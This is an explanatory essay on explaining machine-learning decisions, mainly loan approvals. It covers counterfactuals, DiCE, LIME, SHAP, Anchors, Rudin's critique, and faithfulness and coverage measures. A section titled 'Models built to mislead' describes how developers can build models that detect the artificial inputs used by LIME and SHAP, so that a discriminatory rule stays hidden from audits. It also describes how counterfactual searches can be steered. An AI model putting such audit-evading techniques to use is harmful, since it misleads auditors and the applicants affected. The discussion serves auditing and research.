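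A plausible explanation also doesn't show the model behaves sensibly elsewhere. Altmeyer and colleagues note that a method can find plausible counterfactuals for a model that is also highly vulnerable to implausible ones. They instead generate counterfactuals during training and penalise the model when these differ from real cases, which reduced implausibility by up to 90%. This training helps a lender that is still building its model, but it can't explain a decision an existing model has made.

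### Many true answers, and who picks one

Any input on the other side of the decision boundary gives a true counterfactual, so someone, normally the lender, has to choose which one a loan applicant hears. Asher, Paul and Russell (2020), in *Fair and Adequate Explanations*, show how this choice can hide discrimination. A bank tells a woman who earns €50,000 that it would have approved her loan if she earned €100,000. That may be true, but the bank might also have approved her at €50,000 if she had been a man.

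Counterfactuals can reveal such a bias, but they can't rule one out. In the law school experiment, with distances scaled by the MAD, the counterfactuals for both black students changed their race to white, which proves that the network's predictions for them depended on race. The counterfactuals for the white students left race unchanged. Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual that leaves a feature unchanged is no evidence that the feature was irrelevant. The same applies to debts in the loan model. None of applicant A's three counterfactuals changes debts, but the closest one for applicant B, who owes 15, cuts debts by 5, adds 2 to income and adds 4 to savings.

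US credit law instead requires lenders to give rejected applicants their "principal reasons", in practice no more than four. Official guidance suggests picking the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of those who only just passed. Suppose these people have an average income of 42 and average savings of 4. A is 12 points below them on income and 2 points above on savings, so A's principal reason is income, although saving 5 more would be enough for approval. According to Barocas and colleagues, the two kinds of explanation differ in purpose. Principal reasons justify a decision by naming what counted against the applicant, while counterfactuals are meant to show the easiest way to get a different decision. Giving only easy changes can therefore conceal that a decision rested largely on something the applicant can't change.

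The choice also lets lenders serve their own interests. Loans come with interest rates, so the lender has to decide which offer the counterfactual should lead to. Barocas and colleagues point out that the lender could choose the rate that earns it the most. An applicant who is told how to qualify for an expensive loan may never learn that they could have qualified for a cheaper one.

An obvious response is to give several counterfactuals and let the applicant choose. The method of Mothilal and colleagues, called DiCE, searches for k of them at once by minimising

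(1/k) Σ_i loss(f(c_i), y) + (λ₁/k) Σ_i d(c_i, x) − λ₂ det(K),  where K_ij = 1 / (1 + d(c_i, c_j))

The first term pushes the counterfactuals c_1 to c_k towards the desired decision y, and the second keeps them near the applicant. The determinant det(K) rewards differences among them. For two counterfactuals a distance d apart, it equals 1 − 1/(1 + d)², which is 0 when they are identical and approaches 1 as they move apart. In Manhattan distance, A's savings change and joint change are 3 apart and score 0.94, while the savings change and the income change are 15 apart and score 0.996.

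Mothilal and colleagues tested DiCE on 500 people from each of four datasets about loans, credit risk, income and bail. Nearly all its counterfactuals were distinct and received the desired decision, even when the researchers asked for ten. As the number requested grew, simpler methods more often returned duplicates or counterfactuals that did not receive that decision. On one loan dataset, DiCE's sets were up to eleven times as varied as those from the simpler methods. DiCE's counterfactuals were also further from the original inputs, because a varied set has to include some larger changes. One of the bail examples changed the defendant's race, which a person auditing the model would want to see even though no defendant can act on it.

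DiCE makes it harder to hide an inconvenient answer, but the lender still sets the weights and the distance measure. Barocas and colleagues add that every extra counterfactual reveals more of the model. An outsider with enough of them could reconstruct the model, so companies that want to protect theirs have a reason to offer few.

### Changes in the model and changes in the world

The statement "with an income of 40, you would have been approved" describes what the model returns for a different list of numbers, not what will happen if A earns more. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that their definition holds every other feature constant and uses no causal model of how the features affect one another. This is reasonable for finding errors in a file, because mistyping someone's income doesn't change their debts. Wachter and colleagues also doubt that lenders could build accurate causal models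 and explain them to the public.

The gap is bigger for an applicant who wants to change the outcome, and Barocas and colleagues set out what that applicant has to assume. One assumption is that a change in a feature corresponds to something a person can do. "Increase your income" might mean getting a raise, working longer hours or finding a new job. Another is that features change independently. If a lender also counts length of employment, a new job raises income but resets that count to zero, so an applicant who reaches the stated income that way could still be rejected. Waiting for a raise increases both, so a smaller raise than the lender specified might be enough.

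The same problem can arise in the loan model. Suppose A finds a job that pays 10 more but requires a car, and buys one on credit, which raises A's debts from 5 to 12. A's score is now 40 + 0.5 × 5 = 42.5, so the lender refuses again. A followed the lender's advice, but the lender never mentioned that debts had to stay below a limit. Mothilal and colleagues filter out counterfactuals that break known causal rules, such as gaining a degree while getting younger. This removes impossible advice but wouldn't have helped A, because it is possible to earn more without borrowing.

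People also wrongly assume that going further in the recommended direction is always safe. Barocas and colleagues imagine a model that favours applicants with two to four years in their job and rejects those with five or more. In the loan model, A needs savings of 10, but if A waits until their savings reach 35 to be cautious, the 60-point penalty leads to another refusal. Telling A the range over which the advice holds would prevent this mistake.

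Finally, the advice may fail if the lender has changed its model by the time the applicant returns. Lenders routinely retrain their models as the economy and their customers change, and saving 5 may take a year. According to Barocas and colleagues, Wachter's group wanted the law to treat a counterfactual as a promise, so that an applicant who makes the stated changes gets the loan even if the model has since changed. This would protect the applicant, but the lender would have to grant loans that its current model rates as too risky.

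### Necessary and sufficient reasons

Each counterfactual so far gives new values that would change a particular applicant's decision. Amgoud and Cooper show that this is only one of five forms a counterfactual can take. Their example is a model that picks an outing based on the temperature and a friend's favourite activity. It picks the beach on hot days. It picks the mountain if the day is mild and the friend likes climbing, or if it is freezing and the friend likes skiing. Otherwise it picks the cinema.

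| Type of reason | What it states | Example | Always exists? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global necessary | No case without this gets the decision | Beach: "hot" | No |
| Local necessary | Any other value here would change this case's decision | Mild and climbing (mountain): "mild" | No |
| Global sufficient | No case with this gets the decision | Mountain: "hot" | Yes |
| Local sufficient, sceptical | As above, using only values this case lacks | Mild and climbing: "reading" | No |
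| Local sufficient, credulous | These new values change this case's decision | Mild and climbing: "freezing" | Yes |

The last two rows are easy to confuse. If the friend preferred reading, the model would not choose the mountain in any weather, but freezing weather rules out the mountain only for a climber, not for a skier. Amgoud and Cooper find that nearly all existing methods produce credulous reasons, including every method that picks the closest input under some distance measure. "Savings of 10" is a credulous reason for A, which is why it fails for B.

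Amgoud and Cooper derive the five types from nine axioms and prove that seven combinations of the axioms can't hold together. All seven include Success, the axiom that every case gets at least one explanation. For example, Success conflicts with requiring both that an explanation contain only new values, meaning values the case doesn't have, and that those values guarantee a different decision in every case that has them. This conflict arises with a model that answers yes when exactly one of two features is present. For a case with only the second feature, the new values are "first present" and "second absent". A case with both of these values also gets a yes, so neither value guarantees a no, alone or combined with the other.

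Success, the requirement that every case gets an explanation, also conflicts with giving everyone who got the same decision the same non-empty explanation, made up only of feature values that none of them has. If the refused applicants between them have every value of every feature, no such explanation exists. A lender that wants an explanation for every applicant therefore has to give up some generality, and existing methods do so by not guaranteeing that an explanation holds for other cases.

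Amgoud and Cooper think necessary reasons suit people best because they are short and hold whatever new value a feature takes. Necessary reasons work for features with a few categories, but much less well for amounts of money. Applicant A's refusal, for example, has no necessary reason, because raising income or savings by 1 changes the value but not the decision.

Sufficient reasons that hold more widely exist for A, but they require a higher income. An income of 40 is enough only if savings and debts stay as they are. At 47.5, debts can take any value, provided savings stay at 5. At 74, the lender approves A, B and everyone else, whatever their savings and debts. Ignatiev and colleagues build explanations like the one at 47.5, which name the features to change and the features that must stay fixed, and leave the rest free to vary. In their tests on boosted trees and neural networks, these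 explanations generally required changing no more features than those from popular methods that return a single point.

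## What it means for an explanation to be faithful

An explanation is faithful if it is true of the model. Applicant A's counterfactuals are all faithful to the loan model, and so is every point on A's savings curve. Many popular explanations are not guaranteed to be faithful because they describe a simpler model that approximates the original. Faithfulness comes in degrees because an explanation can make several claims of which only some are true, or one claim about many inputs that holds for only some of them.

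Researchers often require a faithful explanation to do more than match the model's outputs. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines a faithful explanation as one that accurately reflects the model's reasoning process, so it must also be right about the model's internal steps. People tend to mistake a convincing explanation, or one that is true of the world, for a faithful one.

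### Convincing, true of the world, true of the model

Jacovi and Goldberg call an explanation plausible if it convinces people. They imagine a text classifier with an explanation system that highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People would learn to trust the predictions with sensible-looking highlights, and their decisions would improve, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the classifier works. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that neither human ratings nor better decisions are evidence of faithfulness.

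*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) cites a study in which radiologists working with an AI system identified lung lesions 4.7 percentage points more accurately when they also saw highlights meant to show which parts of the X-ray had influenced it. That is a good reason to show radiologists the highlights, but it doesn't establish that the highlights faithfully represent what influenced the model.

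An explanation can also be faithful without being plausible, or even readable. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) discusses systems in which one component describes a model's internal state in words and another reconstructs the state from the description. The two components could develop a private code that allows perfect reconstruction but looks like gibberish to people.

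Faithfulness to the model is also different from truth about the world. *Conceptual challenges for interpretable machine learning* (Watson, 2022) retells a well-known case in which a hospital model predicted a low risk of death for pneumonia patients with asthma. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but doctors had sent these patients straight to intensive care, so more of them survived. "Asthma lowered this patient's predicted risk" is faithful to the model, but a doctor who took it as a medical fact could cause a patient's death. Watson argues that it is legitimate to seek explanations of either the model or the world. Someone who suspects that a diagnosis depended on the patient's race needs to know what the model does, even if the model is wrong, while someone using an accurate model to learn about a disease needs an explanation that respects the biology.

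A model's internal steps can differ from what its outputs suggest. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, describes a model that predicts reoffending from age and criminal history. Both are correlated with race in the data she has worked with, so a second model that uses race could imitate the predictions fairly well. It would produce explanations like "this person is predicted to be arrested because they are black", although the original model never uses race. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake when it claimed that COMPAS, a risk score that US courts use, depends on race.

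Counterfactuals and feature-variation curves avoid this mistake by describing only inputs and outputs. If two programs compute the same loan scores in different ways, A's savings curve is true of both. That is enough for A, who wants to know which applications the lender would approve, but not for an engineer who needs to know which part of a neural network to repair. *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals* (2023) uses a different standard. It accepts that every valid counterfactual matches the model's output by construction, but calls a counterfactual "faithful" only if it is consistent with what the model has learned about the data.

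### LIME and the choice of neighbourhood

LIME explains a prediction with a surrogate model, a simple model that imitates the complex one near a particular input. Ribeiro and colleagues build it in four steps.

1. Make many altered copies of the input x. For a text, LIME deletes random words, and for an image, it greys out random patches.
2. Run the complex model f on every copy z.
3. Give each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance D from x: π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²).
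4. Fit a linear model g that uses only a few features and makes the weighted error as small as possible: Σ_z π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))². The coefficients of g are the explanation.

Someone has to choose the width σ, which controls how much distant copies count. A one-feature version of LIME, applied to A's debts, illustrates the effect of σ. It uses five copies of A with debts of 0, 5, 10, 15 and 20 and everything else unchanged. The loan model scores them 40, 40, 40, 32.5 and 32.5.

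| Width σ | Change in score per extra 1 of debt, according to the fit | A's score, according to the fit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.00 | 40.0 |
| 5 | −0.07 | 39.9 |
| 10 | −0.37 | 39.5 |

The model is the same in all three rows. At a width of 10, A would conclude that paying off their entire debt of 5 adds almost 2 points, when it adds nothing. The fit also turns a sudden drop of 7.5 points at a debt of 10 into a gentle slope, so A wouldn't learn that there is a limit to stay under. At a width of 2, the fit is exactly right near A but doesn't show that debt can ever matter.

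Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if a model is highly non-linear even close to the input, there may be no faithful linear explanation. They suggest measuring how well g fits the copies and showing the result to the user. They also point out that some behaviour cannot be expressed in the terms LIME uses. For example, if a classifier labels every sepia-toned photo "retro", no selection of image patches can explain why.

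### SHAP and what its numbers mean

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced, takes the difference between a case's score and the average score and divides it among the features. It uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a team's winnings among its members. With M features, the share of feature i is

φ_i = Σ_{S without i} [ |S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

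Here v(S) is the expected score when we know only the case's values for the features in S. The formula amounts to revealing the features one at a time, recording how much each changes the expected score, and averaging those changes over every possible order.

For a small example, compare A with a single reference applicant who has the same income of 30 but savings of 25 and debts of 15, giving a score of 42.5. We can change the reference applicant's savings and debts to A's values in two orders.

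| Order | Effect of savings | Effect of debts |
|---|---|---|
| Savings first | 42.5 to 32.5: −10 | 32.5 to 40: +7.5 |
| Debts first | 80 to 40: −40 | 42.5 to 80: +37.5 |
| SHAP value (average) | −25 | +22.5 |

The two SHAP values add up to −2.5, which is exactly the difference between the scores of 40 and 42.5. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy, and they show that LIME's usual settings can violate it, as with the 39.5 in the LIME table. But A can't use either SHAP value to predict how a change would affect the score. Raising A's savings to 25 would raise the score by 40 points, not 25, and raising A's debts to 15 would lower it by 7.5 points, not 22.5.

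People can misread SHAP values even when features don't interact. Suppose none of the lender's customers owes more than 10, has savings above 20 or earns less than 20. Suppose also that their average income is 42 and their average savings are 4. The model is then linear for all of them, and Lundberg and Lee's formula for linear models multiplies each coefficient by the applicant's value minus the average. A's income gets 1 × (30 − 42) = −12 and A's savings get 2 × (5 − 4) = +2. Added to the average score of 50, these give A's score of 40. Someone who read "+2" as "savings are fine" would miss that saving 5 more is enough for approval.

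Another source of error is v(S), because most models can't make a prediction when some features are missing. Lundberg and Lee's practical methods fill the gaps with values from other cases, as if the features were independent. This produces the same unlikely combinations that affect partial dependence plots. Watson considers this approach right for auditing a model but wrong for learning about the world. Calculating SHAP values exactly for 30 features would also require more than a billion values of v, one for each subset, so software usually estimates them from a sample.

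### Rudin's argument that explanations must be wrong

Rudin argues against surrogates like LIME's, writing that explanations of black boxes "must be wrong". The argument has four premises when spelled out.

1. An explanation is a separate model that is supposed to reproduce what the black box does.
2. If it reproduced everything, it would equal the black box.
3. Nobody would then need the black box, because people could use the readable copy instead.
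4. For a real black box, no such readable copy exists.

The explanation therefore differs from the black box for some inputs and is wrong about them. Jacovi and Goldberg similarly argue that an explanation must deviate from the model somewhere, because it approximates the model and so loses information.

The argument seems sound for global surrogates, but its first premise doesn't fit counterfactuals or feature-variation curves. For example, the counterfactual "With savings of 10, A would have been approved" isn't a model and assigns no decision to B, so it can't be wrong about B. An explanation that leaves out information is incomplete, but it is false only if it makes a false claim about what it left out.

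Some surrogates can be defended in the same way. "The score is income + 2 × savings" is false for the loan model as a whole but true for everyone within a distance of 5 of A. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest judging faithfulness separately for different neighbourhoods of inputs, or even for single inputs. The lender would have to state the region along with the formula, and LIME doesn't report the region by default.

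*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) still defines explainable AI as the use of "a second approximate model or variable importance measure". Under that definition, Rudin's first premise covers much of the field but not counterfactuals.

Rudin also objects that even a correct explanation can leave out so much that it makes no sense, which the reply doesn't address. She shows two heatmaps of what a neural network attends to in a photo of a dog, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", and they look essentially the same. Both may correctly show which parts of the photo the network attends to, but neither shows how it uses that information. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) responds that incomplete local explanations can still suggest hypotheses to test. That is true for a researcher who can query the model again, but A can't run such tests.

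Rudin also argues that if an explanation model agrees with the black box 90% of the time, people can trust neither, since a tenth of the explanations are wrong. This is too pessimistic for a single decision, because anyone with access to both models can run them on A and see whether they agree. However, agreement on A's decision doesn't establish that the explanation is right about anything else. The LIME fit with a width of 10 gives A a score of 39.5, which correctly implies a refusal, but it is wrong about what paying off debts would do.

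Her practical advice, to use readable models for high-stakes decisions, doesn't depend on this argument. She reports that a model with three rules, based only on age and the number of past crimes, predicts reoffending as accurately as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 inputs. Where such a model exists, even perfectly faithful counterfactuals are a poor reason to keep the opaque one. Jacovi and Goldberg caution that calling a model "inherently interpretable" is also a claim that needs testing. Researchers once thought that attention, the part of a neural network that weights different words, explained the network's predictions, but later work cast doubt on this.

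### Explanations as idealisations

Many philosophers accept that surrogates are false somewhere but deny that this makes them bad explanations. Physicists explain the behaviour of gases with the ideal gas law, even though it treats gas particles as if they never interacted. Potochnik, in *Abandoning Veritism*, argues that such departures from the truth help people understand, and that those who insist on truth should have to justify doing so. Hatherley and his co-authors make a similar point about human experts, whose explanations often don't match how they reached their judgements.

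This defence needs a way to tell useful falsehoods from harmful ones, and Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, proposes one. She contrasts the gas law with a 2021 Dutch model of nitrogen pollution. To save computation, the modellers assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only 5 km, while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. This attributed too much of the pollution to farms, and the institute later dropped the assumption. The Dutch assumption changed the model's answer, whereas the gas law distorts only factors that make almost no difference at low pressure and high temperature.

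Sullivan takes her test from the philosopher Michael Strevens, who holds that a good idealisation distorts only what makes no difference to the result. She gives three ways to apply the test to a black box b and an explanation model e.

| Rule | What it requires | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Map | Both models give the same output for every input | b(x) = e(x) for all x |
| Elimination | Removing any of the features I that e treats as irrelevant leaves the black box's decision unchanged | b(X − Y) = b(X) for every Y ⊂ I |
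| Probability | One of the other rules holds often enough | P(rule holds for x) > t |

Rudin in effect proves that no readable surrogate of a real black box can satisfy the map rule. Sullivan cites tests in which the best method only approached 85% agreement and LIME often did worse. The elimination rule is easier to satisfy because it applies to one decision at a time.

Suppose an explanation of the lender's decision on applicant A treats income and savings as relevant and debts as irrelevant, and we test it by "removing" debts, which here means trying other values for them. The lender refuses A whatever A owes, so the explanation of the refusal passes. Now suppose A saves 5 more and gets the loan, and the lender gives the same explanation for the approval. This time the explanation fails, because with debts of 15, A's score would be 35 and the lender would refuse the loan. Ignoring debts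 is a harmless simplification when explaining the refusal, but it is dangerous when explaining the approval because A might then borrow more before the next application.

Sullivan knows of no experiment that has run the elimination test, but she finds widespread risks of failure. Counterfactuals are also at risk, because choosing which one to present can hide what made the difference.

A weaker standard comes from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, who holds that a scientific theory needn't be literally true as long as it fits what people can observe. *Scientific Theory of a Black-Box* (2026) applies this standard to explanations of models. An explanation would have to match the model's outputs, which are observable, but it could describe the model's internal workings in whatever way is useful.

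The comparison with science works best for people who know where the simplifications are. Physicists know when the gas law stops being accurate, as Sullivan notes, and an engineer looking for faults can use an explanation that is usually right. A loan applicant receives one explanation, doesn't know its limits and may spend a year acting on it. In that setting, insisting on truth is easy to justify to Potochnik.

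### Consistency and sufficiency

Faithfulness is difficult to measure when it means accuracy about a model's internal reasoning. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that researchers can't observe this reasoning directly, so they rely on indirect tests with different assumptions, and the verdicts can vary between tasks and models. Some tests would reject true explanations. According to Jacovi and Goldberg, one common assumption is that a faithful method gives similar explanations for similar decisions on similar inputs. But the lender refuses A both with debts of 10 and with debts of 10.1, and saving 5 more is enough for approval only with debts of 10, so a faithful explanation has to treat these two cases differently.

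Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, define two measures of how well an explanation agrees with the model's decisions, rather than with its internal reasoning. Let e(x) be the explanation for input x, and let f(x) now stand for the model's decision, not its score.

- Consistency is the chance that another case with the same explanation gets the same decision: m^c(x) = Pr( f(x′) = f(x) | e(x′) = e(x) ).
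- Sufficiency is the chance that another case to which the explanation applies gets the same decision, even if that case received a different explanation: m^s(x) = Pr( f(x′) = f(x) | e(x) applies to x′ ).

In both, x′ is a random case from the input distribution, and averaging over all x gives a score for the whole method.

Suppose 100 applicants have savings below 10, and the lender refuses 80 of them. It tells 60 of the 80 "your savings are below 10" and gives the other 20 a different reason. The lender refused all 60 people who got this explanation, so its consistency is 1. But the explanation applies to all 100 applicants, including the 20 whom the lender approved, so its sufficiency is 0.8. Someone who wants to use the explanation to predict whether the lender will refuse a friend needs to know its sufficiency.

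Dasgupta and colleagues tested both measures on film reviews. They trained a linear model on 80% of 10,433 reviews to predict whether a review was positive. They then compared four ways of highlighting words in the remaining reviews, using five samples of 1,000.

| Highlighted words | Consistency | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| The word with the largest coefficient in the model | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Words chosen by Anchors, which searches for a rule that nearly fixes the prediction | 0.54 | 0.61 |
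| The first word | 0.37 | 0.48 |
| All words | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The first three are in the order one would hope for, since choosing the first word ignores the model. The zeros are misleading. Highlighting all the words has a true consistency and sufficiency of 1, because this model always gives the same prediction for two reviews with exactly the same words. The estimates are zero because no two reviews in the samples had the same words, and an explanation that occurs only once counts as zero. A low estimate can therefore mean either that a method is unfaithful or that its explanations rarely repeat.

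Even the word with the largest coefficient reached only 0.71. The explanation correctly identifies the word that carries the most weight, but the other words in a review can outweigh it. These measures test whether someone could work out the decision from an explanation, not whether the explanation is true. In the loan model, for example, "Each extra 1 of savings adds 2 points" is true of every applicant with low debts and savings well below their income. Some of these applicants get loans and others don't, so the explanation's consistency is below 1.

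The scores also depend on the population the model is applied to. Dasgupta and colleagues divided a census dataset into two populations with different shares of high earners and compared four explanation methods on the same kind of model. Anchors had the highest consistency in one population (0.934) and SHAP in the other (0.885). So a lender can't assume that a method that did well on last year's customers will do equally well on this year's.

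### Faithful but empty

An explanation can have perfect consistency and still be worthless. Even the uninformative sentence "your score was below 50" has a consistency of 1, because the lender gives it only to people it has refused. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that SHAP also has perfect consistency. Its values always add up to the model's score minus a constant, so two people with identical SHAP values must have identical scores. This holds even if people can learn little about the features from the individual values.

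Their definition of sufficiency rules out the lender's sentence, because whether an explanation applies to a case must not depend on the model's decision about that case. It still allows a lender to repeat the application back as an explanation: "We refused you because your income is 30, your savings are 5 and your debts are 5." Everyone with those values is refused, so the sufficiency is 1, but A has learned nothing. Highlighting every word of a film review is also sufficient but uninformative.

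Amgoud and Cooper's Non-Triviality axiom rules out only explanations with no content, so it does not exclude A's own file, which has content. A stronger requirement has to compare what people know before and after the explanation, as Günther and colleagues do with their idea of an informative explanation.

### Models built to mislead

LIME and SHAP explain a model's decisions about real cases using its outputs on artificial ones, and a dishonest developer can exploit this. Artificial inputs often look unlike real applications, so a model can learn to recognise them and apply a harmless rule to them while applying a discriminatory rule to real applicants. The explanation then mostly reflects the harmless rule. Sullivan describes 2020 work in which Dylan Slack and colleagues used manipulated models to keep both LIME and SHAP from identifying the most important feature. Attacks designed for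 LIME didn't work against SHAP, but attacks designed for SHAP also affected LIME, so agreement between the two methods gives an auditor little assurance.

This trick can't make a counterfactual false. The part of the model that recognises artificial inputs belongs to f, so if f approves a changed version of A, it will also approve A if A later applies with exactly those values. But counterfactuals can be manipulated in another way. Searches that move in small steps can get stuck at different answers depending on where they start, and Sullivan, citing 2021 work by Slack's group, notes that this makes manipulation possible. A lender that controlled the starting points could tell applicants like A "savings of 40" if it wanted to discourage them and "savings of 10" if it didn't. Both statements are true of the model, so no test of faithfulness would detect the manipulation.

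Later research reviewed by Günther and colleagues makes the problem look harder to fix. Work from 2024 showed that developers can build a model and its explanations together so that the explanations always look harmless. According to Günther and colleagues, a 2023 proof shows that methods that both score features and help people change a decision become easier to manipulate as the decision boundary becomes more complex. Another 2024 paper found that auditing local explanations after the fact is hard. An auditor can look for explanations that contradict one another or the lender's decisions, but when each explanation applies to only a few possible applicants, there may be very little to compare.

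## How much of a model one explanation covers

We can calculate an explanation's coverage as a probability. If R is the set of inputs it gives any information about, and x is a random case from the input distribution P, then

coverage = Pr( x ∈ R )

For the loan model, this calculation needs a population of applicants. Suppose their incomes are spread evenly from 20 to 60, their savings and debts are each spread evenly from 0 to 20, and the three are independent. Nobody's savings then exceed their income, so the 60-point penalty never applies. The lender refuses 45% of these applicants.

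### Points, balls and boxes

"With savings of 10, you would have got the loan" gives information about two inputs, A's current file and the changed one. A's savings curve applies only to people with exactly A's income and debts. If income is continuous, the chance that another applicant earns exactly 30 is zero, so both explanations have zero coverage. In practice, lenders round to the pound or the penny, so the coverage is tiny but not zero. A curve covers a noticeable proportion of people only if many of them have the same values for the inputs it holds fixed, as they might with marital status or region.

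A closest counterfactual covers more because it guarantees that everyone nearer to the applicant gets the same decision as the applicant. Dasgupta and colleagues treat this guarantee as a claim about a ball around the applicant. In straight-line distance, A's ball has a radius of 4.47 and a volume of about 375. The whole population fills a box with a volume of 40 × 20 × 20 = 16,000, so the guarantee covers 2.3% of applicants.

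A rule that limits each feature covers a box-shaped region of the inputs. For example, the lender refuses everyone with an income below 35 and savings below 7.5, because they all score less than 35 + 2 × 7.5 = 50. This rule covers 15/40 of the income range and 7.5/20 of the savings range, so it applies to 14.1% of applicants.

| What A hears | Region | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| "Savings of 10 would have been enough" | Two points | 0 |
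| The savings curve | A line | 0 |
| The closest counterfactual, Manhattan distance | An octahedron reaching 5 from A | 1.0% |
| The closest counterfactual, straight-line distance | A ball of radius 4.47 | 2.3% |
| "We refuse anyone with income below 35 and savings below 7.5" | A box | 14.1% |

The box covers more than the ball mainly because it does not restrict the value of debts. A ball has to stop growing in every direction as soon as it reaches the decision boundary in any one direction.

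A local explanation can cover less of the data as features are added, especially if the region it covers is a ball rather than a box. In *Guarantee Regions for Local Explanations*, Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2024) generated data in five clusters and fitted a linear surrogate around individual cases. They then looked for the region where the surrogate almost always matched the model, using either a ball or a box. With two features, the ball contained 8% of the case's own cluster and the box contained 82%. With ten features, the ball contained 0.5% and the box 53%.

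### How Anchors finds a rule

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, introduced the best-known method for finding such rules. An anchor for a case x is a list of conditions that x meets, chosen so that the model nearly always gives the same decision to other cases that meet them. If f stands for the decision and z for a random case, a rule r has two properties:

precision(r) = Pr( f(z) = f(x) | r applies to z )

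coverage(r) = Pr( r applies to z )

Precision is another name for a rule's sufficiency. The user sets a precision threshold τ, often 0.95, and the method looks for the rule with the largest coverage among those that very probably reach it.

A simple version of the search builds the rule one condition at a time. Suppose the conditions available for applicant A are "income below 35", "savings below 10" and "debts at most 10", and τ is 0.95.

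1. Start with an empty rule, which applies to everyone. Its precision is 45%, the share of applicants the lender refuses.
2. Try each condition and estimate its precision by running the model on random cases that meet it. "Income below 35" reaches 78%, "savings below 10" reaches 59%, and "debts at most 10" only 28%.
3. Keep the best condition and try adding each of the others. With "savings below 10", the precision rises to 98%. With "debts at most 10", it falls to 56%.
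4. Stop once the precision is almost certainly above τ. The result is "income below 35 and savings below 10", which covers 19% of applicants.

With a threshold of 0.75, the search could have stopped at "income below 35", which has a coverage of 37.5%. To be certain, it would have had to lower the savings limit to 7.5, reducing coverage to 14.1%.

The method estimates the precision of each candidate rule and uses most of its queries on candidates that are hard to tell apart. The simple search can't undo a bad early choice and ignores coverage, so Ribeiro and colleagues keep ten candidates at each step and return the qualifying rule with the most coverage. They drop any candidate that covers less than the best rule so far, because adding conditions can't increase its coverage. According to *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (2023), the default version for text looks for short rules instead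 of maximising coverage, because coverage takes a lot of computation and short rules tend to have more of it.

Anchors with high precision often have low coverage. Ribeiro's group tested three types of model on each of three datasets, and the anchors' average precision was between 93% and 99.7%. Their average coverage ranged from 28.6%, for a logistic regression on loans, to 1.1%, for a neural network that predicted whether released prisoners would be arrested again. *Generating Global and Local Explanations for Tree-Ensemble Learning Methods* (2024) also reports relatively wide anchors for decision trees and random forests, but not for LightGBM, a more complex boosted-tree model.

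Coverage is especially low near the decision boundary. A model gave one man a 57% chance of earning more than $50,000, and his anchor needed nine conditions, including his age, race, sex, education and occupation. He can learn little from such a narrow rule except that almost any change could flip the prediction. This is awkward for lenders, since applicants who only just missed a loan have good reason to want an explanation.

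### Two rules for one census record

The Adult dataset contains 48,842 records from US census data, and researchers use it to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. Dasgupta and colleagues trained boosted trees on about two thirds of it and picked a test record of a 38-year-old married man who worked 50 hours a week in farming or fishing. The model predicted that he earned $50,000 or less. They ran Anchors on this prediction at two precision thresholds.

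| Threshold | Test records the rule applies to | Records with the same prediction | Measured precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7,438 | 7,049 | 95% |
| 0.95 | 1,690 | 1,655 | 98% |

The rules cover roughly 45% and 10% of the test records. The threshold is only a minimum, so the search with a threshold of 0.5 could return a rule that is right 95% of the time.

Raising the threshold added conditions to the broader rule, and the resulting stricter rule covers 5,748 fewer records. The broader rule was right about 5,394 of the records lost, or 94%. The error rate fell from about 1 in 19 to 1 in 48 with the stricter rule. The broader rule is better for someone who wants to know how the model generally behaves, but the stricter one could make sense for someone about to rely on a single prediction, if a mistake would have serious consequences.

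The stricter rule is also harder to use than its coverage suggests. It requires at most a high-school education, no capital gains and a "fnlwgt" of at most 116,736, which is a weight that census statisticians attach to a record. Hardly anyone knows their own weight, so a person who meets the other two conditions usually can't tell whether the rule covers them.

### A region with a simple model inside

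*Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) defines a local explanation of a model f at a point x broadly, as a pair (R_x, g_x). R_x is a region that contains x, and g_x is a simple classifier meant to imitate f inside it. For Anchors, R_x is a box and g_x is a constant, so everyone in the box is assigned the same decision. For LIME, and for methods based on the slope of f at x, the paper takes R_x to be roughly a ball and g_x to be linear.

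They measure how often g_x is wrong inside the region, and how much of the data the region holds:

local loss = Pr( g_x(x′) ≠ f(x′) | x′ ∈ R_x )

local mass = Pr( x′ ∈ R_x )

For an anchor, local loss is 1 minus precision, and local mass is coverage. The definition also lets us measure the coverage of a formula, such as "approve if income + 2 × savings is at least 50". In the region where debts are at most 10, this formula has a local mass of 50% and no local loss. Applied to everyone, it has a local mass of 100% and a local loss of 17%, because it approves many applicants with larger debts whom the lender refuses. Restricted to debts of at most 10, the formula covers more than three times as many people as A's box, and it distinguishes approvals from refusals.

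For Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, a larger local mass isn't always better. An explanation whose region contains only x has a local loss of zero but adds nothing to the decision, while a region that contains every input requires g_x to replace the whole model. They call the smallest local mass over all cases the method's locality, so a single case with a tiny region can determine it. The smaller the locality, the more queries an auditor needs.

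### Three concentric spheres

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg constructed an example in d dimensions to show how small local mass can get. The data lie on three spheres with the same centre and almost the same radius, with a third of the data on each. The model assigns the middle sphere to one class and the inner and outer spheres to the other. In two dimensions, the spheres would be three rings that nearly touch.

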